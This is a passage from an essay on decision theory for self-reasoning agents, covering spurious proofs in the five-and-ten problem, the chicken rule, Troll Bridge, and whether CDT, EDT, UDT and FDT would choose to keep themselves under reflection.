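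The preference for the worse act doesn't have to be built into the agent itself. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by a separate program. If the proof is valid and shows that some act is at least as good as any alternative, the agent takes that act. Otherwise it decides by its own means. In his example, act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10.

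The separate program searches for a proof of the sentence X, "if the agent takes act 1, then U = 5, and if it doesn't, then U is at most 5". Suppose X is provable. The program finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks it and takes act 1, and the payoff is 5. The second half of X is then vacuously true, so X is true. X is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent takes act 1, and checking the proof doesn't protect it because the proof is valid.

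A searcher can do this by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the other act is better now has to include the steps of that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave them out because it concerns a world where the agent takes act 1. So a searcher that tries shorter proofs first may find the spurious one before the natural one.

### The chicken rule

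Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix that Slepnev sets out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether PA proves that the program will *not* take some act. If so, the program takes that act immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose PA proved that the program would not take the $10. The program would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound (proves only truths), it never proves that the program will avoid an act. The program therefore never has to apply its rule of taking any act that PA proves it will avoid, but the rule stops PA from proving vacuous conditionals about the program's options. In Newcomb's problem, for example, PA can't prove that taking one box yields $42. If it did, then since it also proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, it would prove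 that the program doesn't take one box.

The chicken rule in effect makes Levi's weak thesis true by design, because it prevents the program from being certain of its choice in advance. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory, because the program seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the program would keep the rule if it could edit its code. But he also proves that his programs are guaranteed the best result, whatever the true payoffs are, only if they try the highest possible payoff first for every act. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because any act that PA ruled out would get the highest possible score.

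The rule is also less reliable without an oracle. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of part of their survey, Garrabrant points out that an imperfect prover might fail to prove "I take 5" but still prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". A rule that checks only for proofs of "I take 5" would miss the second proof, and the spurious argument could succeed.

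### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem, due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, in which the program reasons strangely even without the usual kind of spurious proof. The program can wade through a stream for a payoff of 0 or cross a bridge, which yields +10 if the bridge holds and −10 if it doesn't. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the program crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, he does this if the program crosses and PA is inconsistent.

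Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so crossing would be safe. But the program chooses the action with the highest proved payoff, and it can prove the sentence P, "if the program crosses, then U = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the program crosses anyway.
2. The program crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 0 or +10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the program doesn't cross.
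4. But the program does cross, and PA can prove this too, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

So if P is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the program stays off the bridge.

Demski objects to the program's certainty that the bridge would blow up. This certainty seems wrong because the program reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. Demski doesn't object to the refusal itself. A program that acts only on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe, because it would have to prove that PA is consistent.

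The program also makes the wrong choice in a version with probabilities. Here it maximizes expected utility and assigns probability 0 to anything it can disprove. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the program crosses because of this rule. If the program were 99% confident that the bridge would hold, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would blow up. Suppose it can prove that crossing yields −10. Then it would never cross to maximize utility, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The program can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing yields −10. It would therefore refuse to cross even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001.

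One reader of the post thinks the reasoning is sane if restated as follows. If the program crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski replies with the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she plays something else. He later concedes that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of mistakes to come if there is an independent reason to consider it foolish. In the probabilistic version, the program has no such reason. It considers crossing foolish only because it concludes that it would never cross for a good reason.

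Another reader suggests that the program's conditional is right for a spectator, since someone who knows the code and sees the program step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the program is deciding whether to cross, and should consider only what crossing would cause. This is the standard causalist objection to EDT, and Demski compares the program to a follower of EDT who refuses to smoke because smoking is a sign of disease. The objection fits this case better than most, because the program's only evidence that crossing is a bad sign comes from the proof that makes it refuse.

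The result puts designers in what Demski calls a catch-22. They need the chicken rule, or something like it, to exclude spurious proofs, but the troll can then punish the program for using the rule.

### A small chance of random action

Making the program slightly unsure of what it will do, on the grounds that no real machine is perfectly reliable, often doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons. A program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious argument on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty may also give the untaken act some probability without giving it a sensible value. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because it imagines taking it with damaged circuits. If it goes left for that reason,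 it may never learn that the right path is better.

A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally take each act at random, at moments it can't predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn what each act leads to. Random trials also help agents that learn probabilities for unproved sentences. Levine describes a method called logical induction, which sets these probabilities like prices in a market where simple programs trade. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, spurious conditionals arise here too. A trader can keep betting that an act would turn out badly, and it never loses money if its bets keep the agent from taking the act. Random trials test these bets, so the trader loses money if it is wrong.

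The trials create problems of their own. Some acts are irreversible, as Garrabrant notes, and an agent that tries everything will eventually shut itself off. An act can also have different results when it is random than when it is deliberate. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an employer who can read her character perfectly. If she steals once at random, the employer can't foresee it and may forgive it as an anomaly. She might conclude that stealing benefits her, but if it became her policy, the employer would see that and not hire her.

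Random trials don't solve Troll Bridge either, because the troll can count a random crossing as a bad reason and blow up the bridge. Demski reports that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and never crosses again.

### Treating the output as a free variable

A designer could also stop the program from reasoning about its actual output. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that for each act, the program should consider a copy of itself that differs only in taking that act at this decision, and work out how well that copy would do. A similar proposal in *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* uses an operator that sets the agent's output inside the sentence to be proved. In the five-and-ten problem, a copy that takes the $10 gets $10, whatever the program can prove about its own choice.

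The difficulty is deciding where to make the substitution. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem runs the agent twice, once to fill the boxes and once to take them. If the substitution changes only the second run, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, as it does in CDT. If it changes both runs, taking one box looks better, but to make that substitution the agent has to recognize the predictor's copy as itself.

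Proof search was attractive because it found copies of the agent automatically. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that a copy may be written in another programming language. Or there may be no exact copy, only an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objects that its proposed repair works by restoring a clean boundary between the agent and the world. That boundary is easy to draw in the five-and-ten problem, but not in the problems that led people to design these agents.

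### Bounding or ordering the search

The oldest formal versions of these programs searched only for proofs up to some maximum length. Slepnev objects that nothing in the problem determines the right maximum. If it is too low, the program misses the genuine proofs, and if there is no limit, it may stop at a spurious one. Starting with the shortest proofs works for two banknotes but can fail when the world is complicated.

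Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that starts with the best outcome instead. It looks for an act that provably leads to that outcome, moves to the next best outcome if there is none, and takes the first act it finds. They cite Benson-Tilsen's result to show that the program gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. But the method goes wrong when it evaluates other programs. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low yield outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the method has to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3. If the method checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

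*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* has the program look for proofs that an act yields *at least* a certain amount, then take the act with the highest proved minimum. Spurious proofs then do little harm. A proof that the $10 bill yields at least 0 doesn't matter once the program has proved that it yields at least 10. A proof that the $5 bill yields at least 20 would make the program take that bill and get only 5, so the proof would be false, and a sound system can't contain it. The program still needs a time limit, which must be long enough for it to find the genuine proofs.

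Löbian reasoning can help agents cooperate, so it would be a mistake to forbid it just to avoid the whole problem. Levine describes two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, they can prove that they will both cooperate, and so they do. Neither will cooperate with an opponent that defects, as long as its proofs are sound.

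### One odd design, or a general question

A sceptic may conclude that researchers have been trying to fix a problem they created by studying an unusual kind of agent. Few real systems choose by searching for proofs about their own code. An ordinary learning program that never reasons about itself has no Löbian problem. Demski notes that such a program will cross the troll's bridge if it starts out confident enough that crossing will turn out well.

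More than one design fails in this way, but not every design does. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the failure to comparing acts. A program that only needs to prove that its act will earn at least $7 is safe, because the proof concerns the act it actually takes, so the conditional isn't vacuous. But a program can fail if it has a fallback option and departs from it only when it finds a proof that another option is better. If the fallback is the $10, the program can prove that taking it would yield $1, and so take the $5 instead. The proof's conclusion is then true only because the program doesn't take the $10. Many practical systems also look for improvements on a default.

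Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it exposes a gap in the theory of choice, and say they aren't worried that future machines will be confused by their own predictions. To compare two acts, an agent has to suppose that it takes each of them, though it will take only one. If its code determines which one it takes, then supposing that it takes the other means supposing something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles, and argue that people understand some of them well. For example, most computer scientists believe that certain hard mathematical problems have no fast solution. People can still describe how internet security would collapse if one existed, and their description would seem right even after a proof that none exists. Logic alone can't explain why that description seems better than any other, since anything follows from a falsehood.

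Some writers doubt there is anything to explain. According to *clarifying logical counterfactuals*, if one knows everything about an agent and its surroundings, the only answer to "what should it do?" is usually the one thing it can consistently do. The agent has real options only when one ignores some of that information, so that several different agents fit what is left. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explores giving up these counterfactuals, or letting the agent's choice affect its beliefs about which code it is running. In the second approach, an agent that supposes it takes the $10 also supposes it has the code of an agent that does, so there is no contradiction. But someone still has to decide what to ignore, or which other code to imagine, and a bad decision could bring back the absurd values.

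Philosophers face the same question about people. If the past and the laws of nature determine what someone will do, then supposing that she does something else means supposing that the past or the laws were different. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that she should judge an option by how likely it is to turn out well in possible worlds where she takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) focus on abilities, and hold that an agent could have done otherwise only if it could have carried out a series of steps, given what it could observe and the resources it had. Both proposals would let the program conclude that the $10 bill is worth $10. Kment's proposal leaves open whether a predictor's copy of the program counts as something the program's decision affects.

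People manage the simple case without a theory. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may believe something strange about taking the $5, perhaps that she would have to be blind to do it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this does her no harm, because she is taking the $10 anyway. The program has an equally strange belief about taking the $10, and it never discovers the mistake because it never takes the $10.

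## Whether a decision rule would choose itself

An agent that can examine its decision rule may also be able to replace it. A buyer can resolve to stop splitting the difference, and a program may be able to rewrite its own code. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is a decision problem, so an agent can use its current rule to decide which rule to follow from now on. Skyrms called a rule self-recommending if an agent using it to choose among rules would choose that same rule.

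### What the test requires

A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would approve keeping it, or adopting another rule of the same kind. Reflective stability is a stronger condition that applies to properties. A property is reflectively stable if agents that have it approve only replacements that also have it.

A satisficer does nothing unless it finds an act with an expected utility above some threshold, say 10, and then it may take any such act. It could approve becoming a satisficer with a threshold of 12, as long as it expected more than 10 from the change, so satisficing is reflectively consistent. But it could also approve becoming an expected utility maximizer on the same terms, so satisficing is not reflectively stable. By contrast, an agent that wants only to make paperclips will ordinarily approve only replacements that want the same thing, because any other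 replacement would make fewer paperclips.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) makes Skyrms's idea a precise test. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face. A rule recommends itself if, given the agent's present credences and utilities, it ranks no strategy above the ones its followers would carry out.

Every rule would fail this test for some agents, so Meacham leaves out three kinds. One agent knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it, so she would rather commit now to betting on heads than rely on her later credences. Another cares about people's happiness now but expects to care only about money later. A third is an alcoholic who would like to sit in a bar without drinking but expects to drink if she goes. These agents doubt their future beliefs, aims or self-control, which is no objection to a decision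 rule. Meacham applies the test only to agents who expect to conditionalize, to keep their utilities and to follow the rule. CDT and EDT both sometimes fail the test even for these agents.

### How an agent following CDT replaces its rule

Suppose an agent that follows CDT will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. The agent can change its decision rule this afternoon, and the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, will examine the agent tonight. The agent reasons as follows.

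1. A change of rule this afternoon will affect what the predictor finds tonight, and so what she puts in the opaque box.
2. If the agent keeps CDT, it will take both boxes. She will probably foresee this, so it can expect only $11,000.
3. If it adopts a rule that takes one box, she will probably foresee that instead, so it can expect $990,000.
4. It should therefore adopt the new rule, even if the change costs almost $979,000.

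This reasoning relies only on causes and effects, so CDT itself recommends giving up CDT, though not in favor of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering the agent a second commitment, to give up smoking in a world where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The agent would refuse, because the commitment would have no effect on the lesion.

By tomorrow morning the agent would refuse the first commitment too, because it could no longer influence what is in the box, and a rule that takes one box would only cost it $1,000. The same reasoning limits which rule it adopts this afternoon. Suppose a second, equally accurate predictor examined the agent yesterday and has already filled a pair of boxes that the agent will open next week. The agent cannot affect what is in them by changing its rule this afternoon. According to CDT, the best rule to adopt takes one box from tonight's predictor and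 both boxes from yesterday's, although the agent can foresee that it will probably get only $1,000 from the second pair.

In Soares and Fallenstein's general description of the replacement, the agent after the change always does what would have been best given the causal relations at the moment it changed. They show the same shift with an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent can expect 2 from making itself cooperate and 1 from staying as it is, so it makes the change. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it refuses, even though its preferences are the same. It now treats the copy's choice as fixed, and it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does.

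Someone who holds an old copy of the agent's code can exploit this. In the case Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He predicts from the agent's original code whether it will pay, and he will release the virus only if he is confident that it will. Before he decides, the agent gets a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse. Taking this chance would protect the agent, because the researcher could predict from the old code that it would do so, and he would not release the virus. But under CDT, the agent assumes that nothing it does now can affect what he concludes from code he already has. If it is sure that he will release the virus, it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, and it would pay up to $49 million to prevent the modification.

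### What an agent following EDT would pay not to know

EDT takes one box in the standard problem without any change of rule, but it does badly when the agent learns what the boxes contain before choosing. If both boxes are transparent, an agent that follows EDT takes both whatever it sees, because its choice gives it no evidence about contents it has already seen. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large prize out. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent would pay for a blindfold, just as it would pay the predictor not to reveal what was in the opaque box.

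Frank Arntzenius gives a case, also discussed by Meacham, in which no prize depends on predicted behaviour. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, EDT favours the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. Without the predictor she would have bet on the Yankees and expected to win $7, so she should be willing to pay up to $14 to avoid hearing the predictions.

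In both cases, the agent avoids information because it disagrees in advance with what EDT will recommend later. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain, an agent that pays to keep the opaque box's contents hidden would rather keep its money and commit its later self to taking one box. Since it can't make that commitment, it keeps its later self ignorant instead. Patrick Maher showed in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory* (1990) that CDT may also recommend against its own later use and against free observations, but never against a free observation if the agent can control its future choices.

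Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT also has a worse fault, which no later choice can explain. In their example, John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. A light in his cell flashes red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. His captors will then erase his memory, and he is certain that he always decides the same way. If he is someone who pays, he may have already paid for the red flash he sees, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although paying can't change how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation depends on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is.

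EDT can also disagree with itself over a simple demand for money. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows the truth, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a message asking for $100 million. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. Once the message arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. Before it arrives, the two policies compare like this:

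| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

An agent that follows EDT would therefore choose in advance to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares note that ratifiability doesn't help, and neither does perfect self-knowledge, because paying still looks better to an agent that knows it is going to pay.

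### Binding and resolve

Some philosophers blame the agent's circumstances for all this. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Accepting any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would accept the first hundred pieces and stop. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's rule is sound and that she only lacks the ability to bind herself.

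Meacham objects that this amounts to saying she would have been all right in a different situation. Her lack of options would excuse the rule only if every rule led to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves in advance, and some rules don't. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen each proposed that an agent who has made a good plan should carry it out, even if another act looks better when the time comes. This approach, often called resolute choice, helps Eve if she made a plan before the first piece arrived.

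Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, doesn't require an earlier plan. The agent works out which comprehensive strategy she would have wanted to bind herself to at the beginning, and does what that strategy prescribes for her present situation. The value of a strategy S is

Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where *ic* and *iu* are her initial credences and utilities, and the sum runs over possible worlds *w*. One can read "w : S" evidentially or causally, so there are two versions of the theory.

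People have asked Meacham why an agent should act on credences she has since revised. He answers that the strategy takes account of what she has learned, because it assigns acts to situations partly according to her current credences. Only the ranking of strategies ignores what she has learned. Which initial credences to use is a harder question. The first ones she happened to have seem arbitrary, so he prefers those she ought to have had before receiving any evidence.

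### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also has the agent evaluate whole policies. The agent finds the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging shows what this can cost. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid after tails. With a perfect predictor, the policies compare like this:

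| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying remains the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. But the person asked to pay has already seen the coin land tails. She knows that she will get nothing for her $100, so under both CDT and EDT she should keep it. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, under UDT she should hand over $100,000 for the same reason, provided she valued money in proportion to its amount.

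Defenders can compare the payment to an insurance premium, which few people regret just because their house didn't burn down. The comparison is imperfect because a householder buys insurance while she still needs it, whereas the person in Nesov's case may first hear of the game after she has lost.

The right policy also depends on how much of what she knows the agent sets aside. If her credence in heads before the toss was only 0.005, paying is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, and she should refuse. The essay *Can you control the past?* suggests that attractive versions of EDT similarly need a policy that one would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" some of what one now knows. Such a theory has to specify how much to forget.

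Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing whole policies helps but is not enough. An agent using a causal version of UDT refuses ordinary blackmail, because it selects the policy that deters the blackmailer. In retro blackmail it still pays, because it treats the prediction the researcher made from its old code as independent of its present choice. UDT therefore also requires an agent to imagine its decision procedure giving a different answer everywhere it runs, including inside someone else's prediction.

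### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory (FDT) on that second idea. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly and someone enters the same sum into each, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same.

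The formal difference from CDT is small. Let V be the payoff, and let do(X = *a*) be the computer scientist Judea Pearl's operator, which sets X to *a* and changes only what depends on X. CDT and FDT then choose the *a* that maximizes, respectively,

E(V | do(Act = *a*)) and E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

Here P is the agent's probability function, x is what the agent has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence. In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends logically on the agent's decision function, so FDT takes one box. In the smoking case the lesion doesn't depend on that function, so FDT smokes.

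Suppose the boxes are transparent, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes if the larger prize were missing. If the agent's function returns "take one" on seeing the million, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If the function returns "take both", it can expect only $11,000, as in the original problem. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see the million. Most philosophers think this is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case that has the same structure, in which a driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue a stranded traveller only if he will pay her $1,000 once he is safely in the city. Many people think that the traveller should pay once he gets there.

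FDT also refuses most blackmail. Suppose paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. An agent that would refuse gets a letter only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that it will pay. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses even after receiving a letter. At an error rate of 0.11%, the average cost of refusing rises to $1,100, so the agent pays.

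An agent that follows FDT has no reason to avoid information, and no reason to bind itself, since it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT is reflectively stable in "fair" problems, those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They have found no exception, but they haven't proved it.

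### A causal theory that includes the decision

Spohn (2012), who had defended two-boxing since 1976, reaches one-boxing by another route in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. An ordinary causal diagram of Newcomb's problem contains the act, the prediction and the money, but not the decision, which is the state of belief, desire and intention that causes the act. Spohn's reflexive decision theory adds the decision to the diagram. If the predictor bases her prediction on this state, the decision causes both the prediction and the act, and the agent can count the million as an effect of deciding to take one box. This involves no backward causation, and Spohn considers it ordinary CDT applied to a fuller description of the problem.

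Spohn's clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and she gets the money whether or not she drinks it. She will have no reason to drink at noon, and because she knows this beforehand, it seems she can't form the intention. Spohn replies that she can decide before midnight to drink, if deciding includes refusing to reconsider. That decision earns her the money and causes her to drink, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

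The solution is less convincing for someone who first hears about the boxes after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account. If she does arrive undecided, the predictor must have relied on something else that influences her decision. Ellery Eells drew the diagram that way, and in his version a causal theorist takes both boxes.

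### An agent that may be inside the prediction

CDT might also recommend one-boxing if the agent is unsure whether it is in a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea behind Neal's argument about Newcomb insurance, that the agent may be a simulation run by the predictor. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. With credence 0.5 that it is a simulation, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

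The result then depends on how the agent divides its credence. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and acts on the result. Overall, she is right 75% of the time. The agent could be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation. A "thirder" gives each of these a credence of 1/3, while a "halfer" gives the first 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

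With a million dollars at stake, a thirder and a halfer both take one box, but they choose differently if the prize is $2,500, a figure that is not in the paper. Taking one box is still the best policy to choose in advance, with an average of $1,875 against $1,625 for taking both. For a thirder, taking one box is better by 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167. For a halfer, it is worse, because 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125.

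Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes some act, and let F(*p*) be the probability that a predictor or twin then does the corresponding thing. Their results depend on the shape of F.

| Dependence on the agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial of a certain kind | A fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and CDT with thirding permits the best advance policy |
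| Any continuous function | A series of simulation models approximates it, with policies permitted by CDT that approach the best ones |
| Any differentiable function | There are self-locating beliefs under which CDT permits the best advance policy |
| A discontinuous function | In some cases, no reasonable theory of self-location always makes CDT compatible with the best policy |

In one of their examples, if a woman cooperates with probability *p*, her twin will cooperate with probability F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. She can treat the twin as running three simulations of her, then copying the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite with probability 1/6. The twin chooses twice, so there are six simulations and one real woman, and her credence that she is the real one should be 1/7. By contrast, if a predictor fills the box only when the agent is *certain* to take it alone,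 the predictor's action depends discontinuously on the agent's policy.

The positive results are weaker than they may sound. They show that the best advance policy is among those CDT permits, but CDT may also permit worse ones. Cooper and colleagues assume that choices at different times are independent once everyone's policies are fixed, and they show that the results depend on this assumption. The agent must also believe that it might be a simulation, even when the predictor doesn't use simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, but a causal theorist who rejects this has no reason to change her choice.

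### A good rule can be bad to have

All of these proposals treat CDT's self-replacement as a defect. Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that a theory of rationality can be correct even if it requires people to make themselves irrational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

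Causal theorists can describe the switch to one-boxing in the same way. Even in the afternoon, the agent would still prefer to convince the predictor that it will take one box and then take both. It accepts losing $1,000 because it is predictable. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce both accept that a rational agent may want to change its rule for future problems while keeping it for those already under way.

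Lewis gave a similar answer in 1981 to one-boxers who ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" He argued that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because it wasn't in the box when they chose. In his view, the predictor rewards irrationality, so nobody should be surprised that irrational people collect the reward. Spohn, who once accepted this answer, now thinks "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". Meacham finds Lewis's answer consistent but unpersuasive, since a follower of EDT will say that an act is rational if a predictor reliably rewards it in advance.

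He thinks causalists do better to point out that EDT's followers also end up poor when the boxes are transparent or when they bet on baseball. Schwarz uses the same two cases in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*. These cases weaken the argument from wealth as a defence of EDT, but a follower of FDT would usually get the million from the transparent boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad rules. For example, a predictor could give money to everyone who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. But they consider Newcomb's problem fair, because its predictor responds only to whether people will take one box, not to how they decide. They admit that they can't yet define fairness. If someone punished anyone who made the same choice as a copy of Fiona, their example of an agent that follows FDT, the punishment would depend only on what people do,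 but Fiona would always lose and other agents might win.

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that it isn't clear that FDT's followers do better. Among people who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT's followers do better only if one counts the blackmail letters they never receive. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count them, but she could get the same benefit by building a follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the dollar, but admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

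Parfit's defence works when other people reward or punish an agent for what they expect it to do, as in blackmail and Newcomb's problem. It doesn't work for the baseball bettor, because nothing she does or is likely to do affects the games. She loses money because she makes bad bets, so her wish to stop using EDT is good evidence against it. Eve's case is similar evidence against CDT, though some may discount it because it involves infinitely many choices.

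### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

Schwarz's other main complaint is that the suppositions FDT relies on are undefined. The agent has to suppose that its decision function gives an answer that it mathematically can't give, which is the same kind of counterpossible that caused problems for the proof-searching programs. If anything follows from a falsehood, then supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. An agent that made this supposition while remaining certain of basic arithmetic would also have incoherent credences, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. It is also unclear what else would change under the supposition, such as whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems.

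Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a satisfactory account, and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians already reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if its own decision were different. The comparison with conjectures is less helpful for an agent that already knows what it will choose, because mathematicians usually don't know whether the conjectures they discuss are true. The formula gives an answer for a given graph G, but nobody has a general method for constructing G.

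Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents could exist. The difference matters in Schwarz's example of a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, although his choice can no longer affect whether he was born. A son who followed CDT would have a much better life, even with the same father.

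### More than one rule passes

Even if FDT or UDT would choose itself, some rival rules would also choose themselves. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of "son of CDT", the rule that an agent following CDT adopts when it can. After adopting it, the agent judges any further change by the causal relations at the moment when it first changed. By that standard, learning to take one box from a predictor that had already made its prediction by then would only lose the agent $1,000, so it keeps its rule. An agent following UDT takes one box whether the prediction was made before or after that moment, and it would also keep its rule. Each agent would reject the other's rule, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. A bad rule would pass too if it included the instruction "never replace this rule".

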